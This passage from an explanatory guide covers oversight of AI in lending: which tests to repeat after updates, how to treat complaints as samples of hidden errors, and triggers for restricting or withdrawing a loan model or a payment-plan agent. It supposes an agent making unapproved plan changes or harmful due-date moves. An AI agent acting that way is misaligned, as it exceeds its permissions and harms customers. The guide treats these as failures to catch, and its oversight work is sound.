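A more accurate model can leave applicants slightly worse off if its mistakes are harder to catch. Suppose a loan model makes 60 mistakes a day and officers catch 18 of them, mostly mistyped figures, which leaves 42. A new version handles typing errors well and makes only 50 mistakes a day, but they are subtler, and officers catch only 5. That leaves 45 uncaught mistakes a day, 3 more than before.

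Repeating every test after every update would be wasteful. The lender can match the tests to the change:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New version of the loan model | Planted errors, and both tests of explanations |
| New letter, payment or ledger software | Override tracing, stop drill and batch recovery |
| New language model or tool for the agent | Stop drill, batch recovery, and the ledger's limits |
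| New officers, or a different workload | Planted errors |

A contract with the provider should require notice of updates, or the lender may not know there is anything to test. The way a system is used can also change without an update. Erpenbach's *Board Oversight of AI* points out that employees may gradually defer to a tool that was meant to advise them, or start ranking documents with a program meant to summarise them. Erpenbach recommends that boards periodically ask which decisions a system now influences, as well as whether someone approved it.

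Complaints can reveal failures that no one thought to test for. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* describes how a European data protection authority fined an online platform after 171 people complained. The platform had deactivated accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings without a person assessing the cases. The company can still appeal.

Wrongly refused applicants rarely know that the refusal was wrong, so a small number of complaints doesn't show that a system works well. The lender should treat each justified complaint as a sample from a larger group of errors. If a customer reports that the agent moved her due date to just before payday, someone should search the ledger for every similar change. If only one affected customer in 50 complains, two complaints could mean 100 bounced payments.

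### Conditions for restricting or withdrawing a system

The lender should also agree before release on what would make it restrict a system or switch it off. It could start with these invented limits:

| Trigger | Immediate response |
|---|---|
| Officers catch fewer than 40 of 100 planted errors in the files they read | A refusal goes out only if the simple scorecard agrees, and people underwrite the rest |
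| Independent re-review finds more than 15 wrong recommendations in 300 random files | The lender returns to the previous version of the model |
| The ledger accepts one unapproved extension | The agent loses permission to change payment plans |
| A stop drill exceeds its time limit | The lender lowers the agent's rate limit until it passes |
| More than 100 of the agent's changes wait over a day for review | The agent makes no new changes until staff clear the queue |
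| Two justified complaints in a week have the same cause | The lender pauses that type of action and searches for other cases |

Monthly scores vary by chance, so the first limit is set below the 50% that officers are supposed to catch. If the limit were 50, a team that really catches half would set off the alarm almost every other month, and the lender would soon start ignoring it. That team would score below 40 in only about 2% of months, while a team whose true rate had fallen to 30% would do so in about 98%.

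The queue matters because unread work produces no overrides and few complaints. Crowley and Priamursky report that in 2024 Bank of America had 200,000 system-generated alerts with no investigator assigned.

Most of these responses restrict a system without removing it. In a radiology example from Gaube and colleagues, a committee limits an AI tool to certain groups of patients, and the clinical lead suspends it for the conditions it has been getting wrong. The lender could similarly stop using its model for self-employed applicants and keep it for everyone else.

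Staff may notice a problem that no trigger covers. The EDPS recommends a formal "stop-the-line" authority, which lets operators halt the whole system without fear of reprisal if they suspect a systemic fault. The lender should give its officers and supervisors this authority and accept that some of their stops will be unnecessary.

Before bringing a system back into use, the lender should have to find the cause of the failure, fix it and repeat the relevant tests. Someone other than the system's owner should have to confirm the results. The lender should withdraw the system if it fails again for the same reason, or if people working without it now make fewer mistakes than people working with it.
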